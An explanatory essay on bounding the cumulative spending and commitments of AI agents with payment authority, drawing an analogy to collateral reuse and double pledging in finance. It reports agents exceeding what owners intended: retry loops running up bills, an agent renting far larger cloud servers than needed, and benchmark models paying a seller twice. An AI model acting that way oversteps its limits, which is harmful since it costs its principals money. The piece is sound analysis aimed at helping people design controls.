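# Bounding the cumulative commitments of AI agents that can pay and reinvest

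## What can an AI agent with money commit its owner to?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, sending messages or filling in forms, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes an agent as a model that proposes actions, a memory, and tools through which the software carries the actions out. When one of those tools is a wallet or a payment card, the agent can spend the money of its principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts.

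Owners usually control such an agent by limiting single actions, such as with a maximum per payment or per day. The agent can stay within all of these limits while the total that its owner owes, or could lose, keeps growing. That total is harder to limit than any one payment because the agent can sign a contract that costs little today and a lot next year, spend its earnings on top of the original money, or hand part of its authority to other agents.

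Suppose the owner of an online shop gives an agent $10,000 to run the business. The agent may pay out up to $200 at a time and $1,000 a day, and it may reinvest the income from sales. It may also create sub-agents, which are other agents that it starts or hires and gives part of its authority. The owner has set no limit on promises to pay later, and has not decided whether the sub-agents share the $1,000 daily limit or get their own.

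Unlike a chatbot on the shop's help page, this agent can bind the shop. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, distinguishes such agents by their ability to create or discharge obligations. By that test, a short script with access to a wallet may qualify, but a sophisticated customer-service bot that cannot commit the shop to anything does not. In either case, the legal principal is still a person or an institution.

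Agents also differ in how much they may do without being asked. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of the security of such agents, sorts them into four levels. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, it transacts broadly within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. At level 3, people set goals and constraints but don't oversee individual transactions. The shop's agent is at level 2 if the owner looks through the books now and then, and at level 3 if not.

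### Four ways to pay

The simplest arrangement is a prepaid wallet, an account that the owner fills and the agent pays from. The agent cannot pay out more than the balance. The wallet may hold ordinary money at a payment company or stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. Stablecoins move on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, where transfers are generally final. In some systems the model controls the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorizes transfers. Mao and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents.

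A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for a particular use, with limits on the amount, the merchant or the period. The issuer declines any charge outside those limits. Newer versions, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, give the agent a token that replaces the card number and works only under set conditions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the card network authorizes each of these payments separately, which suits a weekly order better than a task with hundreds of tiny purchases. If the card is a credit card, the agent can also spend money that the owner has never deposited.

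A mandate is a recorded statement, usually signed, of what an agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. It proves that the owner gave permission, while the card or wallet still moves the money. The best-known format is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work to standardize AP2 now continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards for signing in without passwords. Typical uses are modest, and AP2's examples are buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets for no more than $1,000.

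The fourth way puts the payment inside a web request. Web servers answer each request with a numeric code, and the code 402 means "Payment Required". A standard called x402, started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses this code. As Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes, the agent requests data and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the signature attached. The server checks the signature, often through an outside service called a facilitator, then has the payment recorded on a blockchain and delivers the data. The agent needs no account, session or access key, as Cloudflare's *x402* notes, so it can buy from a seller that neither it nor its owner has dealt with before. Circle's *What is x402?* calls x402 a negotiation protocol because it doesn't specify how the money moves. A related standard from the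 payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo adds sessions, in which the agent sets money aside once and then spends it through many small signed vouchers.

### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose the shop needs packaging, and the owner tells the agent to buy it from one supplier for no more than $200. The owner does not want to wait around for the order. With the owner absent, the purchase goes through the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

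1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which are permissions with conditions attached and no finished order yet. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows the drafts to the owner, checks a fingerprint or face, and signs them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another program that copied them could not use them. The owner can now leave.
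3. The agent fills a cart at the supplier, and the supplier returns a signed checkout with the goods and the price, say $199.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for exactly this cart and signs them with its own key. A hash, a short code that software computes from the checkout, ties both to this cart and no other.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the owner's payment details. The provider checks that $199 is within the $200 and that the supplier is a permitted payee, then issues a token for this purchase.
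6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, who compares them with the cart and starts the payment. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge.
7. The agent and the credential provider receive signed receipts. The banks settle with each other, usually within a few days, and the charge appears on the owner's statement.

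An owner who is present sees the final cart and approves it directly, without open mandates. The supplier or the credential provider can also require the owner's confirmation by returning an error.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an open payment mandate can specify a range for the amount, the permitted payees, the permitted cards or accounts, and a window of dates. The owner can also let the agent reuse the mandate, for instance monthly and at most twelve times, and can then set a total budget. Whoever verifies the mandate keeps a running total of the payments under it and refuses any payment that would take the total over the budget. AP2's sample mandate allows up to $200 to a single merchant and expires after an hour. The agent closes it at $199, thirteen seconds after it is issued.

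AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another, so the shop's owner would have to arrange the sub-agents' permissions some other way.

### How widely agents can pay

By late 2026 large companies offered agents several ways to pay, though the most prominent consumer product still required a person to approve each purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but the wallet is open only to Pro subscribers in the United States, and every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI aims to give the agents more control over time.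 These agents do not yet meet Mao and colleagues' definition of an autonomous financial agent, which must operate without human approval of each transaction.

Visa released a new version of its own agent wallet, Visa CLI, in the same month, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Sellers are a separate obstacle. An agent can put groceries in a cart and pay for them, but each retailer decides whether to allow it, and some ban agents altogether, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

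Payments without a person present are harder to measure. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a meeting held on 16 June 2026. According to the meeting's opening presentation, x402 had reportedly handled at least 150 million transactions, but volumes had since fallen materially, which raised the question of whether incentives had produced the early numbers. The transaction count is also a poor guide to the amount of money moved, because a single payment can be a fraction of a cent. Participants thought adoption of x402 and AP2 was limited, and OpenAI had by then withdrawn an earlier checkout pilot.

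The shop's agent is therefore more advanced than what most people use, but an owner could build something close to it today from a prepaid wallet, x402 and a framework such as OpenClaw.

### Money paid, commitments and exposure

A payment is money that has already gone to someone else. A customer who pays $30 for a bag of dog food owes nothing more.

A commitment is anything that obliges the owner to pay or deliver later, such as a subscription, an order, a loan or a guarantee. Someone who joins a gym for a year at $40 a month pays $40 on the first day and commits to paying another $440.

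Exposure is the most the principal could still lose or have to pay on everything the agent has done so far. Suppose the gym member has an agent that, with full authority, also guarantees a friend's $5,000 loan. No money leaves the account that day, and the friend will probably repay. The exposure is still $5,440, leaving interest aside, because the member would owe that much if the friend paid nothing.

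The account balance reflects only money already paid. If the shop's agent signs up for a one-year software plan at $150 a month, the first payment is under the $200 cap, but the shop must still pay $1,650 over the rest of the term.

### Reinvestment authority

Reinvestment authority is permission for the agent to use what it earns without asking again. If the owner withholds it, the owner moves the sales income into a separate account, and the agent can use only what remains of the $10,000. If the agent spends the full $1,000 a day, the $10,000 lasts ten days.

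If the agent has the authority to reinvest, its income returns to the pool it may spend from, so the $10,000 is only its starting balance. Over a year, the daily cap allows payments of $365,000, provided that sales bring in the cash. Owners have good reason to grant this authority, since an agent that had to ask before every restocking would be of little use to the shop. If the agent can pay only from a prepaid balance, its total payments cannot exceed the $10,000 plus what it has earned. That limit does not apply to its commitments, because the agent can promise money that the shop has not earned yet.

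### Restricting the agent or shaping its aims

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, divides safety methods into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, whatever its goals, while motivation selection shapes those goals so that the system would not do harm even if it could. Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best, because he thought nobody could count on confining a superintelligence forever. The argument is weaker for a shop's purchasing agent, because a bank or payment company enforces the restriction and the agent cannot pay without that company's cooperation.

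In an example from the June roundtable, a customer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the right product for £202. If the customer relies on the agent's aims, the outcome depends on how the model weighs the instruction against the bargain. Under capability control, the payment fails. AP2 uses capability control for most of its checks. It treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires the other parties to verify mandates in fixed code, without a language model. Whether models keep to a limit that nothing enforces is an empirical question.

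Three forms of capability control affect the shop's total. A spending cap limits the money the agent pays out, per payment, per period or overall. An exposure budget limits total exposure by deducting the worst-case cost of each new commitment when the agent makes it. A recursion limit restricts how many times an action can lead to another of the same kind, as when a sub-agent delegates again or the agent borrows against something it bought with a loan. The shop's owner has set only the spending caps.

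## How do small permitted payments become a large exposure?

The shop's agent is capped at $200 a payment and $1,000 a day. Even without borrowing, it can run up a large total within those caps by repeating payments, signing contracts that cost more later, passing its permissions to copies of itself, or reinvesting what it earns.

### Repetition

Under a daily cap, an agent can pay at most the cap times the number of days. At $1,000 a day, the shop's $10,000 wallet runs out after ten days, but the cap would allow another $1,000 every day after that.

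Income can refill the agent's wallet. Suppose each dollar the agent spends brings back 90 cents in sales. The first $10,000 brings in $9,000, spending that brings in $8,100, and so on. Total payments equal the starting balance divided by the share lost in each round, or $10,000 ÷ 0.10 = $100,000. The owner loses only the original $10,000, and the payments take at least a hundred days. If each dollar brings back a dollar or more, the payments can go on forever.

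A refill from the owner's card is riskier, because each one puts new money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, paid for AI coding sessions from a prepaid balance that charged a card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. At dinner, he noticed that one weekend's work had cost $1,000. With automatic refills, the prepaid balance sets the size of each charge but no longer limits the total loss.

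### Deferred obligations

For contracts with equal monthly payments, the total commitment is the number of contracts times the monthly price times the number of months. When the agent signs, its caps apply only to the first payment.

Suppose the agent signs fifty twelve-month contracts at $200 a month each, for software, advertising, storage and so on. It can sign five a day, so this takes ten days. By then it has paid $10,000, which is everything in the wallet, and committed the shop to $120,000 in total, leaving an exposure of $110,000.

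A month later the same payments fall due again, five a day, still within both caps. If sales haven't refilled the wallet, the payments fail, but the shop still owes the money. Three-year contracts would raise the total to $360,000. If the first month is free, the agent pays nothing at signing, so a cap on payments doesn't limit how many contracts it can sign.

Services that charge by use create a similar gap, because the agent can start them before the bill arrives. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026, an agent scanning a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud business and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. This account is secondhand, so the details are uncertain.

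### Copied authority

If every sub-agent gets its own copy of a cap, the total limit is the cap times the number of sub-agents. Ten sub-agents that each have the shop's daily cap can spend $10,000 on the first day and empty the wallet. With a credit card, they could spend another $10,000 the next day. They could also sign all fifty contracts from the previous example in one day instead of ten.

Many agents can be expensive together even when each one is fairly cheap. According to PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days*, Peter Steinberger, the developer of OpenClaw, in one month used about $1.3 million worth of tokens, the pieces of text that model providers charge for. Three people supervised around 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which made 7.6 million requests. The spending was deliberate, and OpenAI, where Steinberger works, covers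 it. The average request cost only about 17 cents, and the average agent used about $435 a day, which would be well within the shop's $1,000 daily cap.

Copies may also make the same mistake at the same time. Mao and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may react alike to the same signal and cause harm together, even though each stays within its authority. Their example is a market crash, but ten sub-agents could also each reorder the same product after seeing the same sales figures. All ten could therefore reach their caps on the same day.

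### Reinvestment

If an agent reinvests everything it earns, its balance after a number of weeks is the starting balance × (1 + weekly return)^weeks. At 5% a week, which would be an exceptional return for a shop, $10,000 grows to about $126,000 in a year ($10,000 × 1.05^52). At 1% a week, it grows to about $16,800.

The owner is richer, but also has more to lose. Someone who meant to risk $10,000 now has an agent in charge of $126,000. Borrowing would speed this up, because the agent could invest more than it had earned.

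The owner of a growing shop may find a fixed cap of $1,000 a day too tight as the balance grows, and set the cap at 10% of the balance instead. The new cap also allows $1,000 a day at the start, but more than $12,600 a day after a year. Over 52 weeks, the fixed cap allows $364,000 in total payments. The 10% cap, recalculated weekly, allows about $1.63 million, even though the owner never raised the percentage.

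### Why checking each payment cannot limit the total

Zhang and colleagues describe authorization as a "local validity filter" that checks whether one transaction follows rules such as the maximum amount and the permitted recipients. A series of valid transactions can still exceed the limit the owner intended if the agent repeats them, splits them up or changes their timing. Several agents can also exceed it by dividing the transactions among themselves while each follows its own rules.

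*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. The company requires approval for any purchase above $100 and limits spending to $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily limit.

Kurady and colleagues argue that checking each purchase more accurately would not help, because no single purchase contains the information needed. If the software looks only at the current order, it has to treat a third $90 order the same way as an identical first one. It can refuse all such orders or allow any number of them, but it can't allow exactly two. A lower cap per purchase would make legitimate orders harder to place, and the agent could still reach the same total by making more purchases.

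*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports a test of this with a system that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The full system keeps a record of earlier requests and can impose a waiting period. A version without this record approved the same request ten times out of ten.

Regulators have dealt with a similar problem in cash reporting. In the United States, businesses that transfer money must report cash transactions above $10,000, which gives customers a reason to split a large sum into smaller ones. As Kurady and colleagues point out, the rules against this practice apply to a series of related transactions, because each one may look fine by itself.

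Software must keep a running total of payments to limit how much is spent overall. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two rules for the same transfer. One only checks the amount against a fixed cap, while the other also checks how much the team has already spent. Some agent tools already keep totals per session or per user.

The shop's daily cap needs a running total too, but it's the wrong total for what the owner wants to limit:

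- It starts again at zero every day, so the agent can repeat the same payments tomorrow.
- It includes the first month of a contract but not the other eleven.
- It covers one agent, so ten sub-agents have ten separate totals.
- If the cap is a share of the balance, the limit rises as the agent earns more.

Better records don't solve this unless the software adds up the right things. Kurady and colleagues note that a complete history can still produce the wrong total, for example if one buyer appears under several identities. They also describe a check that comes too early. An insurer has to refer customers with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks a customer with $210,000 in losses and approves an automatic quote, then receives a document showing another $75,000 and never checks again. The shop could have the same problem if its agent approves a cheap service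 whose price depends on use. These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that the checks can't rule them out.

### A catalog of budget overruns

Agents have repeatedly cost their users more than expected. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to April 2026, drawn from 21 projects that provide software for building or running agents.

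Khan chose GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars from users and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about excessive cost. Khan searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. These were the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken safeguard, 14 requests for new budget features and 5 borderline cases.

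A second person then classified the reports without seeing the original labels. The two raters agreed in 89% of cases on whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. The hardest distinction was between an unfixed bug and a request for a missing feature. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.837. That's high, but it doesn't directly confirm the 63 confirmed overruns, because Khan used a separate grouping to count them.

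Agreement on the cause of the problem was much lower, with a kappa of 0.44. Many cases had more than one cause, so the following counts are only a rough guide. They cover all 110 reports.

| Type of failure | Reports | Projects or project families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry loops: the agent keeps repeating a step | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost reporting: the software hides or miscounts costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context: the agent sends more and more text to the model | 13 | 7 |
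| Growing storage: the amount of stored data multiplies | 13 | 5 |
| Missing budget controls | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation: several sub-agents run up costs at once | 11 | 6 |
| Ignored settings: the software drops options meant for the model provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that use far more tokens than expected | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops are a clear example of repetition, and the delegation failures resemble copied authority. When context grows, each repeated step costs more than the last. If an agent adds one page of notes at every step and sends all its notes to the model each time, it sends 5,050 pages over 100 steps, compared with 100 if it sent only the new page.

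The largest loss in the catalog, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers often fixed these bugs quickly, sometimes on the same day, but Khan found no case in which the fix came before a user had paid. This is partly a result of the method, since problems that developers prevent are unlikely to lead to bug reports about overruns.

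Other reports describe similar loops. In one, a Semafor journalist asked Codex to revive an old project on a remote computer. The agent reviewed the same data repeatedly, and the bill came to just under $500.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a company newsletter, describes a much larger case, which it attributes to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent found a corrupted ledger entry and kept trying to fix it. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services and ran up about $50,000 in charges. That is roughly $3.30 per call, far below the shop's $200 cap. A $1,000 limit on the running total would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, in little more than a minute. But the software would have had to count each charge as it arose, not when the invoice arrived.

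None of this shows how often agents overspend. Khan looked for projects and reports that already showed signs of the problem, and there's no count of agent runs without trouble. The catalog also leaves out private incidents, closed-source products and reports in other languages. It has 52 reports from 2025 and only 18 from 2023, but more people were building agents by 2025.

Khan also examined twenty popular agent projects without selecting them for cost problems, and found relevant reports in twelve. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the original sample. But only one person classified these reports, and a project with one overrun in a million runs would count the same as a project with thousands of overruns.

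Surveys of companies don't fill the gap either. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the company WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. That figure covers AI projects of all kinds, so it can include overruns caused by ordinary planning mistakes as well as by runaway agents.

### From computing costs to purchases

Khan's cases concern the cost of running AI models. They are good evidence that agents can repeat an action many times before anyone notices, and that several sub-agents can run up costs together. An agent that buys things could fail in the same ways, for instance by ordering again because it didn't receive a confirmation.

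The catalog is less informative about the other two routes. A call to a model usually creates no obligation beyond its own price, so the costs stop when someone stops the agent, but a year-long contract continues. Model calls also don't earn money that the agent can reinvest. Purchases tend to be larger, though, so a loop of $200 orders would reach the shop's daily cap after five. Buyers can also return some goods, whereas Jenkins complained that there was no refund button for wasted tokens.

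*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) provides some direct evidence on repeated purchases. It tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers but real payments in a dollar stablecoin. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon) made no payment or budget errors and failed only one task each.

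In one task, the agent had a budget of $0.024. Sonnet paid $0.001 a second time for the same company filing but spent only $0.013 in total, so a budget check would not have caught the mistake. The sellers were trying to get paid twice, and the sums were tiny. The test shows that some models will pay again when asked, but not how often an agent would place duplicate orders by itself.

Chen and colleagues also measured what the models cost to run in a separate set of research tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent per question on data, while running the model cost $2.20. Across all 12 models, running the model accounted for 58% to 99.9% of the total cost, so a cap on the agent's wallet would have applied only to the smaller part of the bill.

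## What did chains of reused collateral show?

An owner's total can also grow because several parties rely on the same asset at once. Banks and brokers have long seen this with collateral, the property that a lender may sell if the borrower doesn't repay. In many markets the lender may also use the collateral to back its own borrowing, and the next lender may do the same. Every loan in such a chain can be properly secured while the debt backed by one asset keeps growing, much as each of an agent's payments can stay within its cap while the total grows.

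### One bond, three debts

Suppose a hedge fund owns a government bond worth $100. It borrows $90 from its prime broker, the firm that lends to it and keeps its securities, and hands over the bond as collateral. The $10 difference, called a haircut, protects the broker if the bond's price falls.

The broker raises the $90 by pledging the same bond to a bank and borrowing against it. This is rehypothecation, a broker's use of a client's collateral for the broker's own funding (Singh and Aitken, 2010, *The (Sizable) Role of Rehypothecation in the Shadow Banking System*). The bank can then pledge the bond to borrow from a pension fund that has spare cash. The one bond then secures three debts: the hedge fund's to the broker, the broker's to the bank and the bank's to the pension fund.

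When the hedge fund repays, the broker must return a bond. It can repay the bank to get the original back, or find another bond of the same kind. Singh (2016), in *Collateral flows and balance sheet(s) space*, explains that under many contracts the broker owes only an equivalent security, just as someone holding a $20 bill as security could return a different one.

Under a pledge, the hedge fund still legally owns the bond, and the broker may reuse it only if the contract expressly allows it. Under a title transfer, which is common in Europe, the broker becomes the owner and promises to return an equivalent bond later. But Singh points out that once a broker has reused a pledged bond with the fund's permission, the fund is in much the same position as under a title transfer. If the broker then fails, the fund has a claim on an insolvent firm instead of a bond.

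### How much debt can one asset support?

Holders don't always pass on everything they receive. Let V be the value of the original collateral and q the share that each holder passes on. The first pledge is worth V, the first reuse qV, the second q²V, and so on. After n reuses, the total is:

S = V + qV + q²V + … + q^n V

Multiplying every term by q gives almost the same series, shifted by one place:

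qS = qV + q²V + … + q^(n+1) V

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S(1 − q) = V(1 − q^(n+1)), so:

S = V(1 − q^(n+1)) / (1 − q)

With $100 of bonds and q = 0.9, three reuses give $100 + $90 + $81 + $72.90, or about $344. Ten reuses give $686. The total stays below V/(1 − q), which is $1,000 here, however long the chain gets. The payments from the shop's refilled wallet, which lost a tenth in every round, followed the same formula.

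The ceiling depends heavily on q. It is $200 if holders pass on half of what they receive and $2,000 if they pass on 95%. If they pass on everything, there is no ceiling, because each reuse adds another $100. A holder could also stop the growth by refusing to pass the bonds on.

A q of 0.9 is plausible. Singh quotes the last annual report of Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008. At the end of November 2007, Lehman held about $798 billion of securities that it was allowed to sell or pledge again, and it had sold or pledged about $725 billion of them, or 91%.

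The $344 is the total value of all the pledges, not the amount anyone stands to lose. A broker in the middle of the chain owes its client a bond and is owed one by its bank. The two obligations cancel out unless one side can't perform.

### Tying reuse to the client's debt

The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, lets a broker reuse a client's property only up to 140% of what the client owes the broker. In Singh's example, a client has $500 in securities and owes $200, so the broker may reuse $280 of the securities.

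According to Singh and Aitken, a broker in the United Kingdom could reuse an unlimited amount of a client's assets. Many brokers agreed to a limit in their contracts, though, so a client's protection depended on what it had negotiated.

The difference is easiest to see in the client's worst loss. Suppose the broker fails and returns none of the securities it reused, but does return the rest, and the client can subtract its own debt from what the broker owes it. For a client with $500 in securities:

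| Client's debt | Reuse under the US limit | Client's worst loss | Reuse without a limit | Client's worst loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| $100 | $140 | $40 | $500 | $400 |
| $200 | $280 | $80 | $500 | $300 |
| $300 | $420 | $120 | $500 | $200 |
| $400 | $500 | $100 | $500 | $100 |

Under the American rule, a client can lose at most 40% of its debt, so a client that has borrowed nothing can lose nothing. Without a limit, the client that has borrowed least against its collateral has the most to lose. The extra 40% is useful to the broker because its own lenders also want a haircut, so it usually has to pledge more than $200 of securities to raise the $200 it lent.

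### Lehman's clients in London

Lehman's London broker, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, on 15 September 2008. Hedge funds that had permitted the broker to reuse their securities could not collect the reused ones from it, because other firms now held them. The funds became unsecured creditors, and the administrators took until 2014 to pay such creditors the full face value of their claims. That was too late for any fund that needed its securities in 2008 to repay its own investors.

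Singh doubts that an American-style limit would have saved these clients. The London firm appears to have broken the existing rules on keeping client property separate, and a limit on reuse doesn't help if the broker ignores it. That is a good reason to check what brokers do, but a weak reason to reject the limit, because the client's loss in the table above depends on both how much the broker may reuse and whether it leaves the rest alone.

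Singh also argues that nobody cheated the clients who had agreed to broad reuse. They were mostly professional investors who had misjudged the risk that Lehman would fail, like people who keep more in a bank than deposit insurance covers. That may be fair to Lehman, but the clients' losses were just as large.

Reuse also helped make the brokers fragile. Singh (2013), in *The Economics of Shadow Banking*, describes the runs of 2008 as a major source of instability at Bear Stearns, Lehman and Merrill Lynch. When a client asks for its securities back, the broker loses something it has borrowed against and has to find other collateral or sell some of its own holdings. Clients who leave early get their securities while the broker can still find them, so every client has a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

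### How long are the chains?

No public register records every reuse. Singh, then at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated the length of the chains from the annual reports of large banks. Singh divided all the collateral the banks received by the part that came from original owners such as hedge funds and pension funds.

In 2007, about $3.4 trillion of original collateral supported $10 trillion of transactions, a ratio of roughly 3.0. The ratio fell to 2.4 in 2010 and 1.8 in 2015, when $3.1 trillion supported $5.6 trillion. The original collateral had shrunk by less than a tenth since 2007, so most of the decline in transactions came from shorter chains. At the 2007 ratio, the 2015 collateral would have supported about $9 trillion.

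If chains could go on indefinitely, then under the formula a ratio of 3.0 would mean that holders passed on two thirds of what they received, and a ratio of 1.8 would mean 44%. Both shares are well below Lehman's 91%, presumably because many of the firms that took collateral kept it.

Singh's more recent article, *Collateral velocity is disappearing behind a digital curtain*, puts the ratio near 2.0 for the past decade and the market at $13 trillion. The market is therefore larger than in 2007, even though the chains are shorter. A limit on chain length would not have prevented this growth, because the amount of original collateral can grow too.

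In a repo, one party sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back later, so it works like a secured loan. Alexiou, Pereira and Rodrigues-Gomes (2026), in *Collateral’s double life in euro repo*, studied 15 million repos from January 2021 to March 2025, using the data European regulators now collect on individual trades. They found that 11.6% of the volume used collateral from an earlier repo, on average more than €49 billion a day.

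Reuse isn't labelled in the trades, so the researchers counted a trade as reuse if a firm had received a security in an earlier repo and passed on the same type of security before that repo ended. This rule is sensible, but a firm that already owned some of the same bonds could have delivered those instead.

Alexiou and colleagues also measured chains directly and found an average length of 2.95 institutions, excluding the original owner. This measures something different from Singh's 3.0, although they take the similarity as a sign that chains are back to their length before Lehman's collapse. The European average includes only chains in which reuse happened, so it can't be below two, while Singh's ratio includes collateral that nobody reused. If 11.6% of repo volume is reuse, each €1 of collateral from other sources supports only about €1.13 of repos. Singh's figure is higher partly because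 it also covers securities lending, derivatives and loans to hedge funds.

Alexiou and colleagues cite other studies that found reuse rates from 3.4% in Australia to 85% among large American dealers. A reuse rate therefore means little unless its source explains which firms and transactions it covers.

### Pledging the same asset twice

In all of these chains, the owner or the contract permits the reuse, unlike when a borrower secretly promises one asset to two lenders. Both practices can lead to too many claims on too little property.

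A recent example is First Brands, an American car-parts company that filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025 with $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026). Prosecutors allege that its founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward faked and inflated invoices and pledged the same collateral two or three times. Both have pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026) reports that another former executive, Peter Brumbergs, admitted double pledging when he pleaded guilty. The department has also accused executives of Tricolor, a car-loan company, of double pledging.

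Much of the First Brands case concerns factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid customer invoices for immediate cash. Suppose a customer owes $100. The company sells the invoice to one lender for $90, then sells it again to another for $90. It has received $180, but the customer will pay only $100. Each lender's records show a $90 advance backed by a $100 invoice, so neither can discover the double sale by checking its own records more carefully.

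A court-appointed examiner reported in April 2026 on how this could have gone unnoticed. According to GTR's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*, the North American lenders typically saw spreadsheets that First Brands had prepared, and did not check them against the invoices. First Brands also collected its customers' payments itself, so it could repay one lender with money from another. When it went bankrupt, it owed these lenders an estimated $2.3 billion. Company executives told the examiner that European lenders often took data directly from a borrower's accounting system, and that teams at Citi and BBVA had turned First Brands down after noticing problems with its information.

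The creditors may wait a long time for whatever they recover. In August 2026 a judge rejected a payout plan that relied on winning about $2 billion in lawsuits by the end of 2028. Claims Journal's *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026) reports that weeks earlier, traders were quoting the company's $1.1 billion rescue loan at about 16 cents on the dollar, even though it was first in line for repayment.

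A limit like the 140% rule would not have stopped double pledging, because it restricts what a lender does with collateral, and here the borrower was pledging the same collateral more than once. *First Brands After Conversion* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins, instead advises lenders to confirm invoices with the customers who owe the money and to give each asset a unique identifier that works across all of a borrower's loans. A second lender could then find out that an invoice was already pledged.

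### Is reuse just ordinary banking?

There is a serious case for allowing reuse. If every lender had to lock its collateral away, the financial system would need far more bonds to support the same lending. *Collateral re-use* (2025), an article on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, finds that reuse makes borrowing cheaper in normal times because collateral can go where people need it most.

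Singh also asks why regulators object to reuse when they let banks lend out deposits. A bank that receives a $100 deposit keeps some of it as reserves and lends the rest. The borrower spends the loan, the seller deposits the money at another bank, and that bank lends most of it again. The total is calculated the same way as for reused collateral, with reserves in place of the haircut. Banks have capital to absorb losses, and Singh thinks haircuts similarly protect lenders that take collateral.

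The comparison is arithmetically sound, but it also counts against reuse. Bank deposits are prone to runs, which is why governments insure them and central banks lend to troubled banks. Hedge funds had no such insurance for securities they had let a London broker reuse, and in 2008 they rushed to withdraw their assets. Singh himself noted in 2013 that regulators still had no framework for brokers as well developed as the one for banks. If reuse is a form of banking, that is a reason to give it similar safeguards.

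Alexiou and colleagues studied about 2 million chains and found that firms that reused collateral gave, on average, a slightly larger haircut than they had received, by 0.09% of the collateral's value. This is evidence against a common criticism of reuse, that dealers can profit by giving a smaller haircut than they receive. In theory, a dealer could take $101 of bonds for a $100 loan, pledge them elsewhere for the full $101, and keep the extra dollar until the trades end. Dealers would then have a reason to make chains longer, and each round would leave less of a cushion against losses.

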